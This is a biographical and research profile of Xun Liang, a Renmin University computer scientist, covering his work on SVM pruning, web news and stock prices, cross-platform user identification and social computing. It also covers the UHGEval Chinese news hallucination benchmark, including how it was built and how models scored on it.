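# The career and research of Xun Liang, professor at Renmin University of China

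## Education, posts and field of work

Xun Liang (梁循) is a computer scientist and a professor in the School of Information at Renmin University of China, in Beijing. He received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in 1993. For most of his career he has worked on neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units), data mining and the analysis of social networks. Since 2023 he has also published on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and how reliable their output is. This work includes UHGEval, a test of how often such models produce false statements when they write Chinese news text.

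### Four terms

Data mining means using a computer to find useful patterns in more records than anyone could read, such as every online news item about a group of companies over several years. Liang's 2006 article *Mining associations between web stock news volumes and stock prices* is a typical case. Its title describes a link between the amount of news about a share and the share's price. A search through enough data will always turn up some patterns by chance, so careful practitioners check a pattern on fresh data before they trust it.

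A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words that really came next in the training text receive higher probabilities. Developers then normally train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers.

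Hallucination is text from a language model that conflicts with the facts, the user's input or the model's own earlier output. One reason for it is that the basic training favours a likely continuation whether or not it is true. Suppose a user pastes in a news report about a new 120-kilometre railway line and asks for the next paragraph, and the model writes that trains will cover "the 210-kilometre route" in an hour. The sentence is fluent and sounds like a newspaper, but it contradicts the report, and a reader who skipped the first paragraph could not notice the error.

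To find out which models hallucinate more, researchers need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because every model faces the same tasks under the same rule, a gap between two scores reflects a difference between the models and not just the questions. Scoring is easy for multiple-choice tasks but much harder for freely written text, because a person or program has to decide which of the many statements in a passage are false, and errors in those decisions make the benchmark less reliable.

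### From Tsinghua to Renmin

The date of the doctorate comes from *Xun Liang 0001*, his entry in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. The entry begins with two 1995 articles on neural networks, both written with Shaowei Xia. One is a 25-page article in the *International Journal of Neural Systems*, and the other is a three-page note in *Neurocomputing* with Jihong Du as a third author. A two-year delay between a thesis and its journal articles is ordinary, so these may well report doctoral work, though the titles alone are not enough to confirm this.

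After 1995, dblp lists nothing by Liang until 2004, when Liang published a sole-author article on multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network whose units are arranged in successive layers. It appeared in the *International Journal of Neural Systems*, where Liang had published before, and one of the 1995 articles had dealt with the same type of network. The shared subject and journal are decent evidence that the earlier and later papers are by the same person, rather than by two people with the same name. Six conference papers followed in 2005, and dblp lists at least one publication for every year from then to 2025.

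Liang's career between the doctorate and the professorship is poorly documented. A bibliography lists papers, not employers, so a gap in it could mean a job outside universities, work that led to no papers, or papers in Chinese-language journals not covered by an international index. There is no good reason to favor any of these explanations. The date Liang started at Renmin is also missing.

Liang's professorship is better documented. Liang (2020) gives his address as the School of Information at Renmin in *Social Computing with Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook on using computers to analyse how people behave and connect on social networks. An undated author note in the Chinese journal *Acta Automatica Sinica* describes him as a professor in that school and lists his interests as neural networks, big data and social networks. In dblp, his affiliation is instead "Department of Computer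 Science". This is probably a department within the school rather than a different employer, since schools at Chinese universities often contain several departments.

dblp also lists an affiliation with the School of Information Science at Qufu Normal University, in Shandong province, but gives no dates or job title. Liang could have held a visiting or part-time position there, which is common among Chinese professors, or the affiliation could have come from the heading of a jointly written paper. "Qufu Normal University" is printed at the foot of the page in a copy of *Noniterative Sparse LS-SVM Based on Globally Representative Point Selection* (Ma and colleagues, 2020), on which Liang is second author. This is very little evidence of a position there, because the line is a stamp showing that someone downloaded the file through the university's subscription on 6 February 2021. Until a dated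 source turns up, Qufu is best treated as an affiliation of unknown kind, and Renmin as Liang's post.

### The author note of 2020

The fullest account of Liang's standing is the author note to the 2020 textbook, which a German bookseller reprints. According to the note, he has written more than 200 papers and 14 specialised books, and has led a "major" project of the National Social Science Foundation and a "key" project of the National Natural Science Foundation of China. "Major" and "key" are names of grant categories, and "chief expert", the note's title for his role in the social science project, is the standard Chinese term for the person in charge of such a grant. Funding from both the social and natural sciences fits a researcher who applies computing methods to social behaviour. The note omits the projects' titles, dates and budgets, so a reader cannot tell from it what they produced.

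According to the note, Liang "has applied for" more than ten national invention patents, one international patent and one American patent. The note has no figure for how many were granted. The "international patent" is presumably an application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor start the patent process in many countries with a single filing, since no office issues a patent that is valid worldwide.

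According to the end of the note, Liang has given invited talks and chaired the "procedural committees" of national and international conferences. The term looks like a literal translation of the Chinese for programme committees, which choose the papers a conference accepts. Notes of this kind normally come from the author or with the author's approval, and are meant to recommend the book. That is no reason to disbelieve this one, but its figures are Liang's own account of himself, with no list to check them against.

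### How many papers?

As of March 2026, dblp listed 121 papers under Liang's name, 41 in journals and 80 at conferences. The number per year varies widely.

| Period | Journal articles | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 2 | 0 |
| 2000–2009 | 8 | 11 |
| 2010–2019 | 17 | 20 |
| 2020–2025 | 14 | 49 |

Of the 80 conference papers, 44 date from 2022 or later. Eight of the 80 are two-page "student abstracts" from the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, each counted the same as a full-length paper.

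The author note's figure of more than 200 papers dates from 2020, while the bibliography's 121 include five more years of work. Only 64 papers in the bibliography (33 journal articles and 31 conference papers) are dated 2020 or earlier, so well over a hundred are missing from it or were counted on some other basis.

Part of the explanation is that dblp covers computer science, mostly in English, and a Chinese professor of Liang's generation will have published a good deal in Chinese. For example, dblp lists the English paper by Ma and colleagues but not the Chinese article in *Acta Automatica Sinica* on the same idea, which is to reduce the data that a certain classification method has to store by picking the most representative points in one pass. dblp also misses some papers from small conferences, such as *An Experimental Study on Number of Support Vectors in N-bit Parity Problem* (2010),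 which appears in Exaly's *Xun Liang*, a list on a site that gathers citation data. The author note mentions 14 books, of which dblp lists one.

These examples show that the bibliography is incomplete, but only a full list of publications from Liang or Renmin could show whether it is missing well over a hundred papers. The figure of 200 is unconfirmed, though plausible for someone who had been publishing for 25 years, often with several co-authors.

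Totals also depend on counting rules, even when two sites cover the same work. CSAuthors' *Xun Liang*, an automatically compiled profile, listed "at least 115 papers" for 1995 to 2024 when copied in September 2025. This figure can be reconciled exactly with dblp. The bibliography has 131 entries, made up of the 121 papers, one book and nine preprints (papers that authors put online before formal publication or without it). Removing the 11 entries from 2025 leaves 120. Three of the remaining works, including UHGEval, appear twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper, and counting each once gives 117. CSAuthors also lacks two conference papers from 2024, which brings the total to 115.

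Sites that sort papers by author automatically are less reliable. In September 2025, Rankless' *Xun Liang*, which uses the open research database OpenAlex, credited Liang with 82 papers and 675 citations from papers that had themselves been cited. By June 2026, a newer version listed 123 papers, about 1,000 such citations and an h-index of 15, meaning that 15 of the papers had at least 15 citations each. Most of the 41 additional papers must be older ones that the site had previously missed or filed under another person, since dblp lists only 11 entries for all of 2025.

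The first journal the newer profile displays for Liang is *SHILAP Revista de lepidopterología*, a Spanish journal about butterflies and moths. No article from it appears in dblp, and a mislabelled record is much more likely than actual work in entomology. The citation figures from the same source are open to similar doubt.

### Other researchers named Xun Liang

Xun Liang could be mistaken for other researchers with the same name. Several Chinese given names written with different characters are all spelled "Xun" in the Latin alphabet, and Liang is a common surname. dblp therefore uses numbers to distinguish authors who share a name, and lists the Renmin professor as Xun Liang 0001.

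Xun Liang 0002 works at the School of Geography and Information Engineering at China University of Geosciences in Wuhan. Xun Liang 0003 works at the School of Software Engineering at Beijing University of Technology. Xun Liang 0003 is easier to confuse with the Renmin professor because both work in Beijing and in the same broad field, so "Xun Liang, Beijing" on a paper about software could refer to either of them.

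A paper's topic is a poor guide to which Xun Liang wrote it, because the Renmin professor's own papers range from option prices to oracle-bone inscriptions, the earliest known Chinese writing. The university listed on the paper is better evidence. An ORCID is better still, because this identification number belongs to one researcher and stays the same through changes of employer. CSAuthors gives the Renmin professor's ORCID as 0000-0002-3431-5954, and the same number appears on the paper by Ma and colleagues. Older papers usually lack an ORCID, so the university and co-authors are the best clues to who wrote them.

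## Research before language models, 1995 to 2022

Much of Liang's early research is about making a learning program smaller without making it worse. One of the two 1995 articles with Shaowei Xia addresses the "N-bit encoder problem", in which a neural network has to pass a pattern through a narrow middle layer and reproduce it on the other side. According to its title, the article gives a solution with a single unit in that layer. Liang published a method in 2007, according to dblp, for removing middle-layer units from a network and adjusting the weights of the remaining units. A year later, Liang and two co-authors applied the idea to another kind of learning program, the support vector machine.

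### Pruning support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts things into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. It learns from examples that people have labelled +1 or −1. If the examples are points on a sheet of paper, training picks the line between the two groups that leaves the widest empty strip on either side. Only the points at the edge of the strip or on the wrong side of it, called support vectors, determine the line's position. Deleting any other point would not move the line.

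Often no straight line will separate the groups. The SVM then compares examples through a kernel, a function K that takes two examples and returns a number, roughly a measure of how alike they are. This has the same effect as drawing the line in a space with more dimensions. To classify a new example x, the machine computes

f(x) = w₁K(x₁, x) + w₂K(x₂, x) + … + wᵣK(xᵣ, x) + b

where x₁ to xᵣ are the support vectors and b is a constant. Each weight w is the support vector's label multiplied by a positive number found in training. If f(x) is positive, x goes into the +1 class, and if it is negative, into the other.

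A support vector machine does one kernel calculation per support vector for every new example, so a machine with 10,000 support vectors is slow. *Support Vector Number Reduction* (Jung and Kim, 2013), a survey of ways to cut the number, points out that the number of support vectors grows with the size of the problem, so more training data usually makes the machine slower.

Downs, Gates and Masters (2001) showed in *Exact Simplification of Support Vector Solutions* how to remove redundant support vectors. A support vector xₖ is redundant if its kernel value for every input x is a sum of fixed multiples of the other support vectors' values, with multiples c₁, c₂ and so on. Removing xₖ and changing each remaining weight wᵢ to wᵢ + wₖcᵢ leaves the output the same for every x.

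A small example makes this concrete. Take three support vectors on a plane: A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1) in the +1 class, and C = (−1, 0) in the −1 class. Use the simplest kernel, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Training gives A and B a weight of 0.25 each and C a weight of −0.5, with b = 0. For the new point (3, 2), the kernel values are 5, 1 and −3, so

f = 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−3) = 3.

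But C is just −0.5 times A plus −0.5 times B. Removing it adds (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 to each of the other weights, and now

f = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.

The machine no longer stores any example from the −1 class, and it still classifies every point exactly as before.

How much this saves depends heavily on the data and the kernel. Downs and colleagues cut 100 support vectors to 8 on a set of diabetes records with the simplest kernel, but found none to remove in several other tests.

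Liang, Chen and Guo (2008), in *Pruning Support Vector Machines Without Altering Performances*, gave the name "crosswise propagation" to the step that passes a removed vector's weight to the others. They tested it on machines trained with LibSVM, a widely used program, and found that typically 1% to 9% of the support vectors could be removed, and in some cases more than half. Removing them did not change classification performance. They also derived a tighter upper limit on how many support vectors a machine needs. Downs and colleagues had published the basic idea, exact removal, seven years earlier.

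The method in *An Effective Method of Pruning Support Vector Machine Classifiers* (Liang, 2010) achieved a much larger saving than 1% to 9% by accepting a small error. Each support vector has a row of kernel values, and the method first groups similar rows into clusters. It then uses orthogonal projection, which finds the closest possible combination of other rows, to identify rows that can be approximated this way. Finally, it deletes the corresponding support vectors and uses the multiples from the projection to correct the remaining weights.

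Across 3,000 experiments, Liang removed 42% of the support vectors, with an average change in accuracy of −0.7%. In some settings, more than 90% could be removed with a loss of under 0.1%. Removing one vector took on average 0.6% of the training time, so removing a hundred would take more than half as long as training. The extra time is reasonable for a machine that will classify millions of new examples, but not for one that will be retrained every day.

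Other researchers were working on the same problem. Kobayashi and Otsu, in *Efficient Reduction of Support Vectors in Kernel-Based Methods*, also used linear algebra on the table of kernel values to find redundant vectors. Jung and Kim placed this method and Liang's in the family that keeps a selection of the original support vectors. They tested one method from each of three families, and Kobayashi and Otsu's appears to have represented this one. The best performer came from another family, which builds a few new vectors instead of choosing among the old ones. It cut the number of support vectors in a pedestrian-recognition program by more than 99.5% with no loss of accuracy. Liang's pruning was a sound contribution, but by 2013 engineers had a stronger option, at least for that kind of task.

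Both pruning papers list Liang's address as the Institute of Computer Science and Technology at Peking University, which also fills part of the gap in the record of his career. By 2012 he was publishing from Renmin.

### Web news and stock prices

While at Peking University, Liang also studied whether news on the web could help explain stock prices. Newspapers and television carried more stock news than anyone could follow, and computers could not process it until it moved online. In *Mining Stock News in Cyberworld Based on Natural Language Processing*, Liang and Chen (2005) collected web news, ran it through software for analysing Chinese text, and trained neural networks to relate the result to stock returns (the gain or loss on a share).

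Liang (2005), in *Impacts of Internet Stock News on Stock Markets Based on Neural Networks*, used a simpler measure, the number of news items, and looked at whether sharp increases in news volume went with sharp changes in price. He concluded cautiously that the experiments showed "probable relations, hinted by the neural networks". The 2006 journal article on news volumes and stock prices addressed the same question.

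Liang (2006), in *Neural Network Method to Predict Stock Price Movement Based on Stock Information*, assumed that good news leads people to buy and bad news leads them to sell, a distinction that a count of news items does not capture. He measured the intensity of the news flow using entropy, a quantity from information theory that is high when messages are hard to predict and low when they are repetitive.

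Cao, Liang and Ni (2012), in *Stock Price Forecasting with Support Vector Machines Based on Web Financial Information*, used sentiment directly. They gathered news from a few large web portals about three companies on China's Growth Enterprise Market, a board for younger firms, and used a program to score how positive or negative it was. They fed the scores and the price data into an SVM and reported that its price forecasts became more accurate. A 2013 article in *Neurocomputing*, with Liang as first author, used support vector regression to relate web financial information to prices. This variant of the SVM uses a formula of the same form, but f(x) is a number, such as tomorrow's price, rather than a choice between two classes.

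These papers are better evidence that news and prices move together than that news can predict prices. Journalists write about a share because it has moved. If a share falls 8% in the morning and twenty articles about it appear by evening, the fall and the articles will be strongly associated, but no investor could have used the articles to avoid the loss. A convincing test would use fresh data and only news published before each price change. Three companies is also a very small sample.

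### Matching one person's accounts

At Renmin, Liang turned increasingly to social networks. One problem was to work out which accounts on different networks belong to the same person when the names do not match. Most existing methods compared public profiles. In *Cross-Platform Identification of Anonymous Identical Users in Multiple Social Media Networks*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2016) considered this fragile because anyone can copy a profile or impersonate someone else. Location and writing style were also problematic clues, since few posts carry a location, and posts on Twitter or Sina Microblog, a Chinese equivalent, are too short to reveal much about style.

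Zhou and colleagues used friendships instead. They argued that practically no two people have the same circle of friends, and that a person tends to rebuild part of that circle on each network. Their algorithm, Friend Relationship-Based User Identification (FRUI), calculates a "match degree" for each candidate pair of accounts, one from each network, and accepts only the pairs with the highest scores.

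A simplified example shows why friendships can reveal that two accounts belong to the same person. Suppose Ana, Bo and Chen use their real names on two networks, and an account called "nightowl" on one network is friends with all three. On the other network, one unidentified account is friends with all three, and fifty others are each friends with only one of them. The account with three shared friends is the best candidate for nightowl. If the match is right, nightowl is also a known person and can be used to identify others.

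The main practical difficulty is the number of possible pairs, which reaches ten billion for two networks with 100,000 accounts each. Zhou and colleagues therefore added two mathematical propositions to make the algorithm more efficient. According to the abstract, FRUI did "much better" than earlier algorithms based on network structure, but the abstract includes no accuracy rate or test network sizes. An algorithm can do much better than earlier ones and still get many matches wrong, so this claim alone is a weak basis for relying on any single match.

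Li and Su published a comment on the paper in 2018. dblp lists no reply to it among Liang's publications. It lists a sequel from the same year, *Structure Based User Identification across Social Networks*, by Zhou, Liang and two others, in the same journal as the original. A further paper in 2019 describes an "unsupervised" method, which does not need a list of known matches to learn from. Such lists are hard to get, so this would make matching possible in many more cases.

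The implications for privacy are serious. A person who opens an anonymous account to discuss an illness or criticise an employer can choose a new name, leave out the photograph and write differently, but most people will still connect with some of the same friends, which may be enough to link the account to their real name. Hiding one's own list of friends is only a partial defence, since the friends' lists may be public. False matches also do harm, because they attribute one person's posts to another. Liang also published papers on distinguishing organisations' accounts from individuals' (2018) and detecting family ties in communication networks (2020), so inferring private facts from patterns of contact was a continuing interest.

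### The 2020 textbook

*Social Computing with Artificial Intelligence* brings much of this work together. Liang defines social computing as "using social methods to calculate society". He divides the book's twelve chapters, after an introduction, into three parts. "Data" covers where records of online behaviour come from and how to collect them. "Models" covers standard methods, including SVMs, and the analysis of text, communities and influence on social networks. It also has sections on "brother learning" and "epiphany learning", which are not standard terms in the field. "Applications" has four chapters, on public security, business decisions, the recognition of oracle-bone characters and the behaviour of online crowds.

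The security chapter uses the example of a bus hijacking, in which a program searches images from social networks for signs of anything abnormal and sends its findings to the people handling the emergency. The oracle-bone chapter includes a discussion of whether the ancient engravers were right- or left-handed.

The last chapter is largely about detecting rumours. One task is to decide from a post's content whether it is a rumour, by training a program on posts that people have already labelled. The other is to find where a rumour began, by using the structure of the network to work back from the accounts it has reached. Both require someone to decide first what counts as a rumour. If the labels come from officials, the program learns to flag what officials regard as false, which may include true reports they have denied.

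In the preface, Liang writes that monitoring public opinion has become "a necessary technology for the state to manage the Internet". The surrounding text leans towards approval, though the sentence alone could simply describe what governments do. Liang also writes that public opinion "needs modern means to manage", and that the ultimate goal of studying online society is to serve the management of society offline. The preface contains nothing about limits on monitoring or what happens to people whose opinions the state dislikes.

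This is one of Liang's few direct statements on technology and society, but it is hard to know how far it reflects his own beliefs rather than convention. The book received state research funding and was co-published by a Chinese university press, and Chinese officials commonly speak of managing public opinion.

In the introductory chapter, Liang briefly acknowledges that big data has brought privacy problems and gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy suspected of obtaining the data of 87 million Facebook users. The next paragraph is again about the value of such data for decision-makers.

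In the same chapter, Liang recommends that social computing pay less attention to causes and more to correlations. His "most typical example" is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches and which he describes as accurate. This was a poor choice by 2020, because the service had greatly overestimated flu in the 2012–13 season and Google had stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. Correlations found in past data can fail when people's behaviour changes, and a researcher who does not know the cause of a correlation will have trouble predicting when it will fail. The same risk applies to forecasts of share prices from news.

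### Graph learning, 2021 to 2023

After the book, most of Liang's papers were about graphs. A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, such as people joined by friendships. Between 2016 and 2019 Liang had already worked, mainly with Aakas Zhiyuli, on representing each member of a large social network as a list of numbers that could be used to predict new links. Many of the later papers use graph neural networks, which build such lists in steps. At each step, the model updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, so after three steps a node's list reflects everything within three links of it.

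Several of these papers propose improvements to the basic method. For example, *Graph Capsule Network with a Dual Adaptive Mechanism* (2022) combines graphs with capsules, which are groups of units that together produce a list of numbers, whereas an ordinary unit produces a single number. Other papers are about training when labelled examples are scarce.

Another group of papers deals with knowledge graphs, in which the nodes are things and the links are facts, such as "Paris – capital of – France". Knowledge graphs are never complete, so these papers try to predict missing facts from known ones. *MULTIFORM* (2022) tries to do this for types of fact with only a few known examples. *DuCape* and *BiQCap* (both 2023) add time, since a fact such as "Merkel – chancellor of – Germany" is true only for certain years. Both use extensions of quaternions, which are four-part numbers convenient for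 describing rotations.

Liang probably supervised this work. He is second author on 32 of the 33 conference papers that dblp lists for 2021 to 2023, usually after one of a small group of recurring first authors. Two of them, Bo Wu and Xuan Zhang, are among the colleagues and students thanked in the preface to the 2020 book. A good number of the 33 papers are about images rather than graphs, including several on semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel in a picture with the kind of object it belongs to.

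## UHGEval, a test of hallucination in Chinese news text

Liang was publishing on large language models by May 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That month, Zhiyuli, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT as a book recommender in *BookGPT*. Liang was the last of the four authors, and two of the others, Aakas Zhiyuli and Xuan Zhang, had worked with him before. They asked the model to score a book from 0 to 10, predict a reader's ratings from that reader's earlier ones, and write a summary from only a title and an author's name. According to their abstract, the model came close to or beat established recommendation methods when it had few or no examples to learn from. They also judged its summaries better than the human-edited ones on Douban Reading, a Chinese book site.

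A model can easily hallucinate in the summary task, since it can produce a confident account of a book's plot without any information about the book.

Six months later, Liang and ten co-authors built *UHGEval* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2023), a test of how well models recognise and avoid hallucinations, or false statements, in Chinese news text. The name is short for Unconstrained Hallucination Generation Evaluation. They published the final version in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology.

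Two grants from Liang's earlier field helped pay for UHGEval. Grant 71531012 from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and grant 18ZDA309 from the National Social Science Foundation also appear in the acknowledgements of the 2020 textbook on social computing. The format of the numbers suggests that these are the "key" and "major" projects in his author note, and that they date from 2015 and 2018, well before ChatGPT.

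### Why unprompted errors?

Researchers need examples of hallucinations to test whether a model can spot them, and the easiest way to get examples is to ask a model to produce them. HaluEval, an English benchmark, told a model to answer questions while misunderstanding them. HaDes, another English dataset, altered some of the words in correct text. Liang and colleagues objected that nobody could tell whether a model would make such errors unprompted.

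In the earlier example of the 120-kilometre railway, a model told to get the length wrong might write "9,000 kilometres", whereas a model writing freely is more likely to mistakenly write "210 kilometres". A program could catch every error of the first kind and still miss the second, which is the kind that would get into a newspaper. Liang and colleagues therefore wanted unconstrained generation, in which a model continues a text without being told to make any particular kind of error.

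The team also hoped such errors could help explain why models go wrong. If a known model wrote a false phrase freely, researchers can rerun it and compare its internal numbers at the false words and the true ones, which may help explain the error. The team also wanted a larger Chinese set, since the two they knew of had 125 and 450 questions. They acknowledge that the method was not new, since two earlier English benchmarks had also collected errors that models made when writing freely.

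The argument is plausible, but Liang and colleagues had no proof that free and induced errors differ, and they left the question for future work. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides some evidence by comparing a trained detector's F1 scores on different sets. The F1 score is high only if a detector catches most errors and raises few false alarms. The detector scored 99.6% on HaluEval's induced errors but only 66–69% on two sets of errors that models had made unprompted. Liang and colleagues expected a gap in this direction, but the result is not conclusive, because the sets differ in other ways too and UHGEval was not one of them.

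### From 737,766 articles to 5,141 errors

Liang and colleagues started with 737,766 articles that Chinese news sites had published between January 2015 and January 2017. They chose old news because the training data of the models they planned to test probably covered the main events of those years. After filtering by length and type, they had 25,005 articles. They cut each one after about the first 100 characters and kept the rest, usually a little over 600 characters, as the reference text.

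The team planned to have five Chinese models continue each opening, but at first it used five copies of Baichuan2-13B, the model that followed instructions best, and added the other four later. As a result, Baichuan wrote 66.62% of the final set. To check whether this imbalance affected the results, the team recalculated the scores on 1,635 items, 327 from each model. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, but most scores rose, in one case by five percentage points.

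Next, the team had to pick one continuation out of five. A program scored each for fluency, and they kept the three most fluent. Of these, they chose the one with the lowest keyword precision (kwPrec), a measure they had devised:

kwPrec = keywords that also appear in the reference text ÷ all keywords in the continuation

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, picks out the keywords, and a keyword counts only if its exact characters appear in the reference. One article in the set reports that Jiangsu province had announced the 100 "green foods" its consumers liked best. A model continued the article with a claim that Jiangsu was one of the country's most developed provinces for green food production. Of the six keywords GPT-3.5 found, "Jiangsu", "national" and "green food production" appear in the reference, while "developed", "province" and "one of" do not, so kwPrec is 3 ÷ 6 = 50%.

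kwPrec measures overlap with one article, which is only a rough guide to truth. In this example, "province" counts against the continuation even though Jiangsu is a province. A false continuation can also score 100%. If an article says a company earned 30 million yuan in May and 50 million in June, a continuation could swap the two figures and still get full marks.

A rough guide is enough for choosing suspicious text because a check follows. Suppose the five continuations, from most to least fluent, have kwPrec scores of 60%, 40%, 50%, 20% and 10%. The procedure picks the second, which has the lowest score among the three most fluent. The last two look more suspicious but are excluded because they are less fluent.

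GPT-4 then compared every keyword with the original article and explained any that it flagged as unreasonable. In the Jiangsu example it flagged "developed" and "one of", because no evidence showed that the province was a leader in green food. Nine annotators, all native speakers with at least a master's degree in journalism, checked the results. They marked as few words as possible. If a text calls *Journey to the West* an American novel, they would mark only "American", because changing that word corrects the sentence.

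The paper gives the number of candidate continuations as 17,714 in the main text and 17,503 in an appendix, a small discrepancy that does not affect the final set. GPT-4 flagged errors in 8,314 of them. The annotators kept 5,141 of these and rejected the rest, either because they could not confirm an error or because the text was unsuitable, for instance if it repeated the opening.

Nearly four in ten of the texts that GPT-4 flagged failed this check, so human review was worthwhile. Annotators spent about 40 seconds on each item, which is not long for comparing about eight keywords with an article of several hundred characters. Liang and colleagues accept that some labels may be wrong. The annotators also did not see the texts that GPT-4 had passed as clean, so UHGEval will contain few errors of the kinds that GPT-4 tends to miss.

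The set cannot show how often models hallucinate, because every step of the selection favours errors. Liang and colleagues come close to using it that way when they treat the share of candidates that reached the final set as the likelihood of hallucination in each type of news. Those candidates had already been selected as the most suspicious of the fluent continuations. The shares may still be a fair guide to which types of news cause more hallucination. They are higher for sport and finance, which are full of numbers, than for science.

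The labels also rely on the published article being true, which is the same difficulty as in rumour detection. This hardly matters for a football score, but it could for the 1,242 items in the category that includes politics, law and military affairs.

### Three forms of test

In the simplest form of the test, which Liang and colleagues call discriminative, a model reads the headline, date and opening of an article, followed by a continuation. It then judges whether the continuation, or one keyword in it, is realistic. Half of the cases contain an error, so guessing would score about 50%.

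In the selective form, the model sees two continuations of the same opening, one false and one from the real article, and chooses the more accurate. Guessing would again score 50%. In the generative form, the model writes its own continuation, and a program compares it with the reference text using kwPrec and three standard similarity measures.

The model never sees the rest of the article in any of these. In one worked example from the instructions, the continuation quotes "John Cummings", supposedly the head coach of the basketball club Alba Berlin. No such coach exists, but a model can detect the error only if it has learned who coached the club in 2015. Even a very good model might have no way to detect an invented attendance figure or an invented name for a minor official. A score near 50% could therefore mean that a model is bad at spotting errors, or just that it lacks knowledge of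 old news.

### Results in 2023

Liang and colleagues tested eight Chinese models and three from OpenAI. All eleven date from 2023.

| Model | Judging keywords | Judging sentences | Choosing between two | kwPrec when writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4-0613 | 70.04% | 57.42% | 55.20% | 28.47% |
| GPT4-1106 | 69.48% | 57.38% | 60.35% | 30.94% |
| GPT3.5-Turbo | 53.72% | 50.02% | 49.03% | 27.74% |
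| Xinyu2-70B | 52.94% | 55.04% | 57.93% | 33.93% |
| Xinyu-7B | 49.58% | 48.66% | 50.58% | 28.64% |
| Qwen-14B | 52.86% | 50.58% | 54.74% | 32.95% |
| Aquila-34B | 53.62% | 49.86% | 54.29% | 34.36% |
| Baichuan2-53B | 52.13% | 50.81% | 54.67% | 26.45% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 51.63% | 46.88% | 50.23% | 25.51% |
| InternLM-20B | 50.92% | 51.01% | 49.43% | 31.10% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 50.80% | 43.87% | 43.59% | 24.53% |

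With about 5,000 questions, guessing would usually score between 48.6% and 51.4%. Only three of the eleven models, the two versions of GPT-4 and Xinyu2-70B, scored higher than that at judging sentences. Most models did better at choosing between two continuations, and six beat guessing. But even the best, GPT4-1106, picked the false text about four times in ten.

ChatGLM2-6B chose correctly only 43.59% of the time, which is too far below 50% to be chance, so it must have been biased toward the false text. One possible reason is that a journalist wrote the true continuation, while another language model wrote the false one, which a program then selected for fluency. A small model that favours text resembling its own output would tend to choose the false continuation.

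GPT-4's lead on keywords may partly reflect its role in building the test. The same version, GPT4-0613, labelled the keywords, and the final set contains only texts in which the annotators confirmed an error that it had found. It had the full article when labelling but not when taking the test, so it was not simply repeating its earlier answers. But a model is likely to judge the same things unreasonable both times, which could account for part of the 70.04%. Its much smaller lead on sentences fits this suspicion. Liang and colleagues have another explanation for the gap between keywords and sentences, which could also be true. They say that the fluency of a whole sentence misleads a model, while a single keyword does not.

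They also draw too strong a conclusion from one comparison. From the June to the November version of GPT-4, accuracy rose by about five points at choosing but fell at judging, by 0.56 points on keywords and 0.04 on sentences. They call this a "seesaw phenomenon", in which one ability improves at the expense of another, but the falls are so small that they could be due to chance.

In the writing test, kwPrec counts a true statement as a miss if the journalist left it out, so the highest score in the table, 34.36%, does not mean that two-thirds of the keywords were false. The journalist's own next sentence would automatically score 100%, because it is part of the reference text. GPT-4 was the best judge of other models' text but only middling at writing, so the forms of the test evidently measure different things. Writing is the form closest to what users do with a language model, and it has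 the weakest scoring.

### The Xinyu models

Xinyu2-70B ranked second at choosing between continuations and third at judging sentences. Liang and colleagues say this "to a degree" confirms the value of models trained for a particular field. According to an appendix to the paper, the Institute for Advanced Algorithms Research in Shanghai and a laboratory of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, built the Xinyu models. Most of Liang's co-authors on UHGEval work at one or the other. Xinhua staff also helped to label the data, and Xinyu-7B generated 424 of the false continuations.

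None of this is improper, since the appendix discloses it and Xinyu-7B did no better than guessing. The more serious problem is that the training data may overlap with the test. Xinyu2-70B is Meta's LLaMA2-70B further trained on Chinese text and news, and at least some of the test articles are Xinhua reports. If those articles were in its training data, the model could have picked the true continuation from memory. Liang and colleagues report no check for this. Xinyu2-70B's second place is therefore weak evidence that training on news helps a model avoid errors in new stories.

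### Use since publication

Later researchers mostly cite UHGEval as an early Chinese benchmark. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) and the question-answering benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) both cite it. In *C-FAITH* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues credit UHGEval with automating the construction of a benchmark for text continuation. They wanted to do the same for question answering, and produced 60,702 Chinese questions from 1,399 encyclopedia-style documents.

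C-FAITH, however, returns to induced errors. Its multiple-choice and true-or-false questions use false answers that a model was instructed to write as the wrong options. This allowed a set more than ten times the size of UHGEval to be built without an annotator checking each item, but Liang and colleagues had warned against this approach. Their objection does not apply to the C-FAITH questions that a model answers in its own words.

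The clearest criticism of UHGEval is about its scope. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) lists it among several benchmarks that "tend to be task-specific", since it covers only free-form Chinese text. The paper's alternative, HaluCheck, covers English and Chinese. It also tests whether a model can locate and correct an error, and whether it can find the step at which an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, first went wrong. The criticism is fair, because UHGEval consists entirely of short continuations of news from a two-year period, and a good score on it is weak evidence of how reliable a model is on medical advice or computer code.

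The software for running the test last changed in October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. The site's *eval-suite* page, which gives no date for its counts, lists 167 users who marked the project as a favourite and 14 downloads of the installable package in the latest month. People can also get the data by other routes, so the download count understates use. The package offers a shorter set of 1,000 items for cheaper testing and can also run HaluEval. There appear to be no published UHGEval scores for the leading models of 2026.

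### Newer models on other tests

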